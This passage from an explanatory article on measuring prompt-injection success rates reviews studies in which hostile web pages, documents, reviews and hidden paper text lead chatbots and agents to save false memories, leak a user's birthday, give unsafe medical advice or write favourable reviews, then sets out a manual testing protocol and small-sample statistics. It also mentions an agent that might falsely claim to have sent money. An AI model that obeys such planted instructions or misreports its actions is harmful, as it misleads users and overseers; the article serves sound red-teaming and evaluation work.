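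A user's risk in a typical conversation depends on how often she makes related requests, as well as on the end-to-end rate. Suppose that Mina's chatbot runs on GPT-5.5, it has read the hostile page, and one in 20 of her later conversations is about gardening. GPT-5.5 had an end-to-end rate of 58.0% for related requests and zero for unrelated ones, so the attack would affect about 3% of her conversations (0.05 × 0.58). But the entry stays in memory, so the attack could succeed each time she asks about gardening.

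### What simulated tests assume

All these rates depend on how closely the rebuilt harness matches the product. The circulated system prompt for Claude, at about 252,000 characters, was too expensive to use in every trial, so the researchers cut it to about a tenth of that length. On 50 test pairs, the attack succeeded 32 times with the full prompt and 31 times with the short one. This suggests that shortening the prompt had little effect, but it can't show that the circulated prompt was accurate. Accuracy matters because write rates changed greatly when the researchers put the same model into another provider's harness. They also tried some successful attacks by hand on the live sites.

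*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) instead tested OpenClaw in a real environment, a virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat, a web browser and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The researchers attacked it with 169 test cases through seven channels. A model judged whether each attack succeeded, and where an attack should have left a trace, the researchers also checked outgoing emails, transaction records or changed settings. Without such checks, a judge that relies on the agent's own account could be misled if the agent falsely claims to have sent money. Total success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across five models. None of the attacks aimed to plant a memory, so these figures cannot be used to check the rates reported by Pulipaka and colleagues.

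LivePI also shows how much an overall rate depends on the choice of test cases. Only 15 of the 169 cases used group chats, where the attack succeeded on every model. The lowest overall rate, 10.7%, corresponds to 18 successes. Group chats would account for 15 of these, leaving about 3 in the other 154 cases. A benchmark with equal numbers of cases for each channel would have given the same agent a much higher attack success rate.

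The choice of goals similarly affects the results of memory injection tests. Across all the attacks and defences in the tool-based design, GPT-5.4 saved 42.7% of false commercial preferences and 35.4% of invented personal facts. The first figure is more relevant to concerns about shops promoting themselves, and the second to concerns about false medical details.

A study's assumptions about the attacker can matter even more. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker is another user of the same agent. This attacker gets the agent to store malicious records just by sending it queries, without a hostile document. Those records then mislead the agent when a victim uses it. They report a high success rate across several agents, but the attack works only if the attacker's queries can affect the memory that the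 agent uses for the victim. Keeping each account's memory separate would stop it, and they recommend memory isolation as one defence. Their success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a web page can plant an entry in Mina's private account.

Finally, every trial in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments begins with the assistant reading the hostile document. The 99.8% write rate therefore applies only when the assistant has read such a document, and no simulation can measure how often that happens to real users.

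*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether outsiders can get text to a chatbot in the first place. The researchers studied 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website and found them on 10,417 sites. Fifteen could gather text from the site for the chatbot to use, without separating the owner's text from material such as customer reviews. In their manual audit, about 13% of randomly chosen e-commerce sites had already exposed their chatbots to third-party text. The count of 10,417 overstates the number of working chatbots, since only 125 of 200 sites the researchers spot-checked had one that replied.

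Kaya and colleagues measured attack success separately, in controlled experiments modelled on the settings they had seen. Injected prompts made the chatbot perform unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases when the plugin did not clearly label who wrote each message, and in 0–25% when it did. These chatbots answer customers' questions, and the attacks did not target long-term memory. The 13% is the share of sites where an attacker could have left an instruction in a review, and the audit did not establish that anyone had.

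## Repeated manual trials on live chatbots

After running their simulations, Pulipaka and colleagues tested four chatbots by hand through the products' public websites. They wanted to check that attacks that had worked in the rebuilt harness also worked on the real products, and in particular that they had correctly reproduced how each product passes an uploaded document to its model. They tested 25 cases on each chatbot, each case pairing a document with a memory.

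ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the intended memory in 24 of 25 trials, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 16. The paper reports the Gemini result in an appendix and the other three in the main text. Someone who reads only the main text will see 70 successes in 75 trials (93%) instead of the full count of 86 in 100.

Claude's 96% is surprisingly high compared with its write rates in the simulation, which were 64.2% for behaviour goals and 6.5% for action goals. The main reason is probably that the researchers tried only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the simulation.

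### How selection affects the success rate

Let q be the share of all cases in which the attack succeeds in the simulation. Let r be the share of those successes that also succeed on the live product, and let s be the share of the simulation's failures that succeed on the live product. The live success rate over all cases is then

qr + (1 − q)s

Pulipaka and colleagues measured q and r. They did not try any of the simulation's failures on the websites, so s could be anything from 0 to 1. The live rate is therefore between qr, if s is 0, and qr + (1 − q), if s is 1.

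For Claude's behaviour goals, q is 0.642 and r is 18/19, so the two limits are

0.642 × 18/19 ≈ 0.61

0.61 + 0.358 ≈ 0.97

The live rate over all behaviour cases could therefore be from 61% to 97%. For action goals, q is 0.065 and r is 6/6, which gives a range from 6.5% to 100%. The six successful trials provide almost no evidence about the 93.5% of cases that had failed in the simulation.

The table repeats the calculation for all four chatbots. The simulation rates are those for the tool-based design.

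| Chatbot and type of goal | Write rate in simulation | Successes on live site | Possible live rate over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, behaviour | 99.4% | 12 of 13 | 91.8–92.4% |
| ChatGPT, action | 97.0% | 12 of 12 | 97.0–100% |
| Claude, behaviour | 64.2% | 18 of 19 | 60.8–96.6% |
| Claude, action | 6.5% | 6 of 6 | 6.5–100% |
| Kimi, behaviour | 95.0% | 12 of 13 | 87.7–92.7% |
| Kimi, action | 81.0% | 10 of 12 | 67.5–86.5% |
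| Gemini, behaviour | 88.6% | 10 of 13 | 68.2–79.6% |
| Gemini, action | 67.0% | 6 of 12 | 33.5–66.5% |

The selection matters a great deal for Claude but hardly at all for ChatGPT, because nearly every attack on ChatGPT had succeeded in the simulation and there were few failures to leave out. Both chatbots have a total of 24 of 25, but only ChatGPT's is a reasonable estimate of its live write rate for cases of this kind.

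Claude's total also covers a different mix of cases. The other three chatbots each had 13 behaviour goals and 12 action goals, while Claude had 19 and 6. The researchers don't explain the difference in the appendix, but Claude had saved so few action goals in the simulation that they had little to choose from.

The ranges assume that the researchers picked their cases at random from the simulation's successes, but the appendix does not describe how they picked them. If they preferred short documents because those were quicker to upload, and short documents were easier to attack, r and both ends of the range would be too high. The ranges also treat every measured rate as exact. Allowing for chance variation would widen them, especially where r comes from only six trials.

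According to the appendix, live success rates should be close to 100% if the rebuilt harness is accurate. That follows only if the attack gives the same result every time on the same document. Suppose instead that every behaviour case had a 64.2% chance of success on each attempt, both in the simulation and on Claude's website. Choosing cases that had already succeeded would then not raise the live success rate, and Claude would save at least 18 of 19 entries in only about one test in 400. Claude did save 18 of 19, so this assumption is unlikely to be right.

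Two explanations remain. The attack may consistently work on some documents and fail on others, in which case it would fail again on most of the documents where it failed in the simulation, and the live success rate would be near 61%. Or Claude's website may have been easier to attack than the simulation, in which case the live rate could be much higher. A couple of dozen live trials on the documents where the simulated attack failed would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

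### What the live tests establish

The tests provide good evidence that the attack transfers from the simulation to the product. Transfer was uncertain beforehand because write rates depended heavily on the harness. In the researchers' comparison on 100 pairs, GPT-5.5 saved the false entry 97% of the time in the harness modelled on ChatGPT, 3% in the one modelled on Claude and 1% in the one modelled on Gemini. If the simulated ChatGPT harness had been wrong in an important detail, the attack would probably not have succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts on the real site.

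The evidence of transfer is weaker for Gemini, where more than a third of the attacks failed on the website. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that Gemini's inconsistent handling of memory explains the failures. Their reconstruction of Gemini was also the least certain, because they had to supply its memory tool themselves.

Tests of attacks that succeeded in a simulation can show which of them fail on the product, but they miss attacks that failed in the simulation and would work on the product. A company that relied on Claude's low simulated rate for action goals would care more about the missed attacks.

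In the live tests, each chatbot saved false memories from many different documents, and coincidence is unlikely to explain so many entries that match what the attacker intended. But the appendix leaves out details that another tester would need to repeat the work, including what accounts the researchers used, how they cleared the memory between trials, whether they tried any case more than once, and who decided that an entry matched. It reports only whether the chatbot saved the memory, so these results aren't comparable with the end-to-end rates from the simulation.

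### Other repeated tests

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, report larger numbers of trials on ChatGPT. In their main experiment, the user asked ChatGPT 5.3 to summarise a web page containing an attacker's instruction. They compared two ways of getting ChatGPT to follow it. Their own technique, which makes the user's request and the start of the page look like a worked example for the model to imitate, succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). An older technique, which makes the model appear to have already finished the user's task, succeeded in 4 of 136 (3%).

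The researchers used the same request in every trial, and wrote both the request and the attacks in Korean. Their technique depends on guessing what the user will ask, so the 72% applies to a user who asks for a summary in the expected way. A user who asked a specific question about the page might be harder to attack. Yang and colleagues list the fixed request among the study's limitations, and add that small differences in tone affected whether the attack succeeded.

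The paper doesn't give a rule for what counted as success or explain why the two techniques had different numbers of trials. It is also unclear whether the 168 attempts include any made while the researchers were still improving the wording. The paper refers readers to an online repository for the detailed methods. These gaps are unlikely to account for the difference between 72% and 3%, but they make the 72% less certain.

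Yang and colleagues also ran a demonstration on ChatGPT 5.2, in which a planted page led ChatGPT to send an invented user's birthday to the researchers' server. The server logged the request with the birthday in it, so the evidence does not depend on ChatGPT's account. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and give no success rate. The 72% can't be used as one, because it comes from a different version of ChatGPT and covers only the first part of the attack.

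Some authors have hidden instructions in their scientific papers in the hope of getting favourable reviews from language models. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions in *Publish to Perish*. For a first experiment, they randomly picked two papers that a machine learning conference had rejected. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to review each paper five times unchanged and five times with a hidden instruction demanding a positive review without any criticism, always in a separate conversation.

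The two papers' average ratings were 8.7 and 8 out of 10 with the hidden instruction, and 8.3 and 8 without it. ChatGPT also listed weaknesses in every review, whether or not the paper contained the instruction. If the researchers had tested only the altered papers, they could easily have attributed the very high ratings for rejected work to the hidden text. Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger instructions and tested them on 26 rejected papers, and the attacks generally worked.

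### A protocol for manual trials

Suppose a tester wants to know how often pages like Tansy Lane's get a false shopping preference into a chatbot's memory. Running 50 attack trials and 50 controls at five minutes each would take her a little over eight hours. The following steps guard against errors that more trials alone would not remove.

1. She settles the attack text in a pilot and then stops changing it. The pilot is for finding a wording that works, and its trials don't count towards the success rate. She then runs new trials with the final wording, known as a confirmation, and measures the rate from those alone. Otherwise luck will inflate the result. Suppose she tries ten wordings five times each, and every one of them really works 40% of the time. There is about a 60% chance that at least one wording will succeed four or five times, which looks like a success rate of at least 80%.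 In new trials, the same wording would succeed about 40% of the time.

2. She draws her cases at random from a list that she wrote beforehand. If she chooses them as she goes along, she may favour pages that look likely to work. If she has already run a simulation, the draw must include its failures. She could, for example, draw 25 successes and 25 failures and weight the two results by how common each group is. Suppose that 5 of Claude's 25 failed behaviour cases worked on the live site. With the figures from Pulipaka and colleagues for the rest, the live rate would be about 68% (0.642 × 18/19 + 0.358 × 0.20), a single estimate in place of the range from 61% to 97%. For Claude's action goals, she should spend most of her trials on the simulation's failures, because they make up 93.5% of the cases.

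3. She fixes the number of trials before she starts. This stops her from ending the test at a moment when the results happen to look good. If an attack works half the time, at least eight of ten planned trials will succeed only about 5% of the time. Suppose instead that she checks after five trials, stops if at least four have succeeded, and otherwise continues to ten. She will then report a success rate of 80% or more about 20% of the time, for exactly the same attack.

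4. She returns the account to the same starting state before every trial. If a false entry survives from an earlier trial, she may count it as a new success, or the chatbot may see that it already has the entry and save nothing. A fresh account for each trial is the safest choice. If that is impractical, she can clear the memory and the old chats, then check that both are empty. She should also use a new web address for each trial, in case the browsing tool has kept a copy of an earlier version of the page. Yang and colleagues changed a small part of the address each time for this reason.

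Some of this work can be automated. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in five commercial assistants, used their web interfaces because the APIs did not offer long-term memory. The researchers logged in by hand to accounts made for the study, since the sites asked for CAPTCHAs and two-factor codes. A script then opened the chats, submitted the prompts and recorded the replies. On Gemini, the script reread each reply until two consecutive readings matched, to avoid recording a half-finished answer. Manual testers can also record incomplete answers if they copy replies too early.

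5. She mixes control pages with the attack pages in a random order. If she ran all the attack pages on Monday and all the controls on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could create a difference between them or hide one. The controls also need to continue for as long as the attack trials do. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 108 simulated consultations with injected instructions and 108 without, using a program instead of consumer websites. When the model first recommended a treatment, it gave unsafe advice in 102 of the attacked consultations and 4 of the controls (or one, according to the paper's breakdown by scenario). The picture was different at the follow-up question in the scenarios about opioids, where 18 of 36 attacked consultations still contained the bad recommendation but so did 10 of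 36 controls. Without the controls, the researchers would have attributed all 18 to the attack.

6. She writes down what counts as success at each stage before she sees any results. For the first stage, the rule might be that the memory list contains an entry with the intended meaning within ten minutes. For the last, it might be that the chatbot puts Tansy Lane first when she asks for a garden shop in a new conversation. She usually can't score retrieval separately on a live product, because she can't see which memories the system gave to the model.

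Without a written rule, a tester can choose whichever definition of success gives the more striking figure. Lee and colleagues had named the first recommendation as their primary outcome, and the success rate at that point was 94.4%. At the follow-up question in the same consultations, it was 69.4%. The rule should also cover ambiguous cases. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes memory tests in which Gemini often asked the user to confirm before it saved anything, so a tester has to decide whether an entry counts if the user approved it. She must also decide how to treat trials in which the chatbot never opens the page. If she hosts the page, her server's log will usually show whether the chatbot fetched it.

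7. A second person scores the results without knowing which page the chatbot read. The tester wants to know whether her attack works and may have hopes about the answer, so she could read an ambiguous entry generously after an attack page and strictly after a control. For example, she might accept "interested in Tansy Lane" as a false preference in one case and dismiss it as a harmless note in the other. She can prevent this by giving the second scorer only the memory lists and the later replies, in random order and with the original conversation removed. The scorer may still guess the condition when an entry is very unusual, but those entries are also the easiest to judge. If the two people disagree, the tester reports how often and explains how they settled it. More trials won't correct a one-sided scorer. When Pulipaka and colleagues checked their automated judge on action goals, it had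 made few errors, but every one counted a failure as a success.

8. She keeps every trial and publishes the full count, including the failures, the trials she excluded and the reason for each exclusion. She records the date, the settings and the model name shown in the menu, and reports the pilot separately. This prevents her from dropping inconvenient results, whether deliberately or because a failed trial seemed like a technical fault at the time. It also lets readers recalculate the rate under a different rule. Percentages alone are not enough. *PromptSleuth* reports that three phrasings of an instruction to remember something worked on ChatGPT 100%, 60% and 40% of the time. Those differences would mean much more with fifty trials of each phrasing than with five.

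A tester whose attacks all fail needs to describe that result as narrowly as she would a success. *PromptSleuth* and most of the other studies reported successes, but *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) reports a manual test in which every attack failed. The researchers tried eleven handwritten prompts on the language model that controls a robot, including attempts to corrupt its memory by pretending to be its operator. The paper calls this a "scoped manual control" and explicitly does not claim that the model is robust in general. The researchers also published all eleven prompts, so another tester can rerun them or try others.

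## How to report a success rate from a small sample

When Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attack by hand on ChatGPT's website, ChatGPT saved the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases. The tester wants to know the true probability of success, which the measured rate of 96% only estimates. Another 25 attempts under the same conditions might have produced 22 successes, or 25. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The usual level is 95%, which means that if many testers each ran such a test and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

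### The binomial model

The standard calculation treats each trial like the toss of a biased coin. If the true success rate is p, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. Statisticians call this the binomial model. If the true rate is 90%, a tester will see at least 24 successes in 25 trials about 27% of the time. If it is 80%, she will see them less than 3% of the time. A result of 24 out of 25 therefore fits a true rate of 90% easily and a true rate of 80% badly.

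The statistical model assumes that the probability of success is the same in every trial. If the provider added a filter after the twelfth trial, there would be no single rate to estimate. Some documents can still be easier to attack than others. If each trial uses a new document drawn at random, the chance of success before each draw is the average over all the documents, and p is that average.

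The model also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that for a given p, the result of one trial does not change the probability that the next succeeds. A false memory left over from an earlier trial would break this assumption. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Not an A11y*, where they attacked AI agents that operate Android phones. They tried to restore each phone to the same state before every trial, but warn that a settings page left open from the previous trial could have reduced the steps an agent needed in the next one.

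### Three intervals for the same result

Most textbooks begin with the normal interval, which uses the bell curve as an approximation. With p̂ for the measured rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 24 out of 25, this gives 88.3% to 103.7%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 25 out of 25, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that 25 trials leave no uncertainty. For 0 out of 25, it likewise shrinks to exactly 0%. With 25 trials, the normal interval extends below 0% or above 100% whenever there are one to three successes or one to three failures. Attacks that nearly always work and defences that nearly always hold tend to produce results in these ranges.

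The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, comes directly from the binomial model. Its lower limit, 79.6%, is the true rate at which 24 or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit, 99.9%, is the rate at which 24 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval (1927) still uses the bell curve but calculates the chance variation separately for each candidate value of p, instead of calculating it once from the measured rate. Its limits are

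(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. In effect, the formula centres the interval on the rate the tester would have measured with about two more successes and two more failures. For 24 out of 25, that centre is 89.9% and the interval is 80.5% to 99.3%.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 88.3–103.7% | 80.5–99.3% | 79.6–99.9% |
| 22 of 25 | 75.3–100.7% | 70.0–95.8% | 68.8–97.5% |
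| 16 of 25 | 45.2–82.8% | 44.5–79.8% | 42.5–82.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 100–100% | 44–100% | 29–100% |
| 0 of 25 | 0–0% | 0–13.3% | 0–13.7% |

The methods give nearly the same interval for 16 successes in 25 trials, where the measured rate is far from both 0% and 100%. Near those extremes, the normal interval is seriously misleading. If an attack really works 96% of the time, a tester who runs 25 trials has a 36% chance of seeing 25 successes, and her normal interval will then exclude the true rate. Her nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate in only about 64% of such tests, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the exact interval.

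The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is narrower and comes close to 95% on average, although it can fall short at particular rates. It is a sensible default for 25 trials, but the exact interval is preferable for very small samples and for claims that a rate has passed some threshold. For example, an attack with a true success rate of 43% would succeed in three out of three trials 8% of the time, yet the Wilson interval for that result excludes 43%. The exact interval starts at 29%, so it includes 43%. OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack to work at least half the time. A tester who wanted an exact interval entirely above 50% would need six successes out of six, or nine out of ten.

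The same problem can affect large experiments. In their simulations, Pulipaka and colleagues calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results and measuring how much the rate varies. Claude never saved a false preference under the simpler of their two attacks, so every new sample also contained only failed attacks, and they reported the result as 0.0% ± 0.0. For the searched attack on GPT-5.5, they reported 99.8% ± 0.3, a range that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval for those 499 successes out of 500 has a lower bound of 98.9%. The error is small with 500 trials, but the same method would also give ± 0.0 for three successes out of three.

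### The debate over normal and Bayesian intervals

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal interval for evaluations of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, was objecting to the common practice of publishing scores with no measure of uncertainty. He had mostly large evaluations in mind, and he suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000 questions.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agreed that evaluations need error bars but argued against calculating them with the normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short,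 while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well.

The normal interval seems to be the wrong choice for manual tests with 25 trials. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for evaluations with thousands of questions, but they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how large a sample it needs, and that better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples. Miller's advice on related questions, paired comparisons and planning remains useful, because most of it does not depend on sample size.

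A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). For 24 successes and one failure, its middle 95% runs from 80.4% to 99.1%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this range. A 95% confidence interval can't be read this way, because its 95% describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many tests.

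The main objection is that the prior can affect the answer. Suppose a sceptic expects the attack to work about 10% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as ten trials. After 24 successes in 25, his best estimate is 71%, compared with 93% under a uniform prior. An informative prior can be useful if it comes from good earlier evidence, but earlier tests of a chatbot may have used a different version or a weaker attack. For a published result, the uniform prior is easier to defend. Readers who prefer a different prior can apply it themselves if the tester reports the number of successes and trials.

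### When every trial fails

With no successes, the only question is how high the true rate could be. If the rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the top because there is nothing to exclude below zero. For 25 trials,

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

At 95% confidence, a tester who sees no successes in 25 trials can rule out only true success rates above about 11%. The table above gives 13.7% because its two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error at the upper end, rather than 5%.

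When every trial fails, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit on the success rate as 3/n, where n is the number of trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when the success rate p is small. The limit is 12% for 25 trials and 3% for 100. To support a claim that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 consecutive failures, which would take 25 hours at five minutes per trial. For Claude's 500 failures in the simulation, the limit is 0.6%, which describes the result more accurately than 0.0% ± 0.0.

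The rule also applies to control pages. If none of 50 harmless pages produces the planted entry, the true rate for harmless pages could still be as high as about 6%. That rate is far too low to explain an attack that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, but it could explain one that succeeds in only three of 50.

The limit accounts only for chance variation in trials like those in the test. For the eleven handwritten prompts that all failed against a robot's language model, the formula gives an upper limit of 24%. That limit may not apply to the prompts an attacker might write, because the eleven were not a random sample of them.

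### Comparing two chatbots

ChatGPT saved the intended memory in 24 of 25 trials and Kimi in 22 of 25. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether such a difference could easily be due to chance. If the two chatbots were equally vulnerable, the four failures would be split between them at random, and the split would be at least as uneven as one and three 61% of the time (p ≈ 0.61), because only a split of two and two is less extreme. The results therefore provide no real evidence that ChatGPT is more vulnerable than Kimi.

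The measured success rate is eight percentage points higher against ChatGPT than against Kimi. A 95% interval for the true difference, using Newcombe's method based on the Wilson interval, runs from 9 points higher for Kimi to 26 points higher for ChatGPT. The interval includes zero, but it is too wide to show that the two are equally vulnerable. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives about an 83% probability that ChatGPT's true rate is higher, which justifies running more trials but not publishing a ranking.

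The interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for small AI evaluations, also emphasises intervals and effect sizes over significance tests. The software still calculates p-values because many journals and readers expect them.

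Small samples can reveal large differences. Gemini saved the memory in only 16 of 25 trials, and Fisher's test comparing it with ChatGPT gives p ≈ 0.011. But four chatbots make six pairs, and each added comparison raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. The strictest common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives 0.008, and the Gemini result narrowly misses it. The result is still significant under the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences a researcher reports.

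A tester can calculate beforehand how many trials she needs. For separate trials on two products with true rates p₁ and p₂, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 90% from 70%, she needs

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 59

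trials on each product, or about ten hours of work in all. If she plans to use Fisher's test, which is stricter than the formula assumes, she should allow about 70. With only 25 trials on each, she would miss the difference more often than she found it. To tell 96% from 88%, the rates measured for ChatGPT and Kimi, she would need nearly 180 on each.

She can often save some of this work by testing both products on the same documents and comparing the results document by document. If a document is easy to attack on one product, it is probably easier than average on the other too, and the comparison cancels out that shared variation. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula shows that pairing halves the variance of the difference. (His own worked example puts the reduction at a third, but that is an arithmetic slip.)

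### Repeated trials of the same attack text

Suppose a tester writes five attack texts, tries each five times, and sees 20 successes. Her 25 trials are not independent trials of attacks in general. In the extreme case, four of the texts always work and the fifth never does, so the 20 repeat attempts add no information beyond the first attempt with each text.

The design effect measures this loss of information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits it to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The formula is

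design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per text and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between texts. If every text works equally well, ρ is 0. If each text either always works or always fails, ρ is 1. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 25 trials contain about as much information as eight independent ones (25/3 ≈ 8.3). The Wilson interval for an 80% success rate then widens from 61–91% to 46–95%.

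Repeating the same texts more times helps very little. In an example from Miller, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes ρ one third. With that ρ, five texts tried five times each would be worth about 11 independent trials. Ten tries of each text would raise this only to 12.5, while ten texts tried five times each would raise it to 21. Five texts could never be worth more than 15 independent trials, however many times the tester repeated them.

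ρ is usually unknown and can vary widely. Qiu estimated it at about 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. With five trials per text, 25 trials would amount to about 6 effective trials at ρ = 0.74 and about 22 at ρ = 0.037. Neither estimate comes from prompt injection, but wording style made a very large difference in Pulipaka and colleagues' simulations, which suggests that ρ can be high when a tester's texts differ in style.

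Qiu also found that when 100 maths problems came from only ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score just 51% of the time. The interval was about as wide as it was for problems from 100 separate templates, although the scores varied more than three times as much from one sample to the next.

Statisticians can try to correct for this afterwards. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate how closely the results within each group agree. On three real evaluations, these were 1.1 to 3 times as large as ordinary standard errors. Other researchers use a mixed-effects model, which gives each prompt its own baseline success rate. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one for repeated runs of the same prompt.

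Such corrections have little data to draw on when there are only a few groups. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51% to 85% with ten templates. A similar correction achieved 53% coverage with 40 programming tasks from two projects, and 0% with one project. Widening the interval using a value of ρ from separate pilot data restored coverage to 93–98% for single attempts. Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model of the groups also gave accurate coverage in small simulated samples. A simpler solution for a manual tester who wants to know about attacks in general is to use 25 different texts once each.

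Whether the tester needs to do this depends on what she is estimating. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address this in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, they distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different intervals. If the tester claims only that her five texts work 80% of the time on average, differences between the texts are not a source of error, and five trials of each are informative. If she claims that texts of this kind work 80% of the time, her sample is only five texts.

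The report recommends that evaluators explicitly choose a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The report is about benchmarks, but this advice applies equally well to manual tests. A separate NIST draft, open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers automated benchmarks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Stopping at the first success

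A tester who only wants a proof of concept can reasonably stop as soon as an attack works. The trouble starts if she turns the result into a rate, for example by reporting 25% because the attack worked on the fourth attempt. If the true rate is p, the average of the rates reported in this way is

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

If testers stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of attempts, their average reported rate will be too high. For a true rate of 20%, the average is about 40%. One tester in five succeeds on the first attempt and reports 100%, and the low rates from testers who need many attempts do not bring the average back down to 20%.

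The number of attempts still gives some information about the true success rate. If the first success comes on the tenth attempt, an exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.3% to 34%. If it comes on the first attempt, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. A tester who has already stopped at the first success should therefore report which attempt succeeded and leave out the percentage. The chance of at least one success in several attempts, called the any-of-k rate, differs from the one-shot rate she was trying to estimate.

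A tester who wants a success rate can run all the trials she planned, even after the first success. She can also decide beforehand to stop at a later success, such as the fifth, and use a formula designed for that stopping rule. If the fifth success comes on trial N, the estimate 4/(N − 1) is correct on average. A fifth success on trial 21 gives 4/20, or 20%.

### Writing up the result

Some samples are too small to support more than a description. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran five trials of each attack in each configuration of their phone agents, 420 trials in all. They state that the rates are "descriptive results" for those configurations and not precise estimates for a wider population. This is fair, because even five successes out of five have an exact 95% interval of 48% to 100%.

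Readers may still compare the percentages, so the counts need to be easy to find. With the Gemma model, instructions hidden in a notification succeeded in all five trials of one configuration and two of five trials of another. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.17 for this difference, even though the rates are 100% and 40%. Pooling the trials would produce a narrower interval, but it would also combine attack routes with very different success rates, which ranged from 50% to 100% for one framework running Gemma.

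A good report of a small test gives the successes and trials before the percentage, names the interval method, and identifies what the tester sampled. It also states whether she fixed the number of trials beforehand. The interval covers only chance variation, so she has to mention separately anything else that could move the rate, such as selected cases or a judge who makes mistakes. For the ChatGPT result, the published details support a sentence like this:

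> On ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, the attack got the intended memory saved in 24 of 25 cases (96%; 95% Wilson interval 80.5–99.3%). All 25 were chosen from cases where the attack had already succeeded in a simulation, so the interval does not cover cases that failed there. It also does not measure how often ChatGPT later used the memory.

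## When two success rates can be compared

Yang and colleagues got ChatGPT 5.3 to follow the instruction on a planted web page in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). Pulipaka and colleagues got ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking to save a planted memory in 24 of 25 cases (96%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the two teams used different attacks, delivered them differently and wanted ChatGPT to do different things, so the gap doesn't show that the newer version is easier to attack.

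*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem. The paper studies jailbreaks, attacks in which a user gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, but most of its reasoning applies equally to memory injection.

### What a success rate estimates

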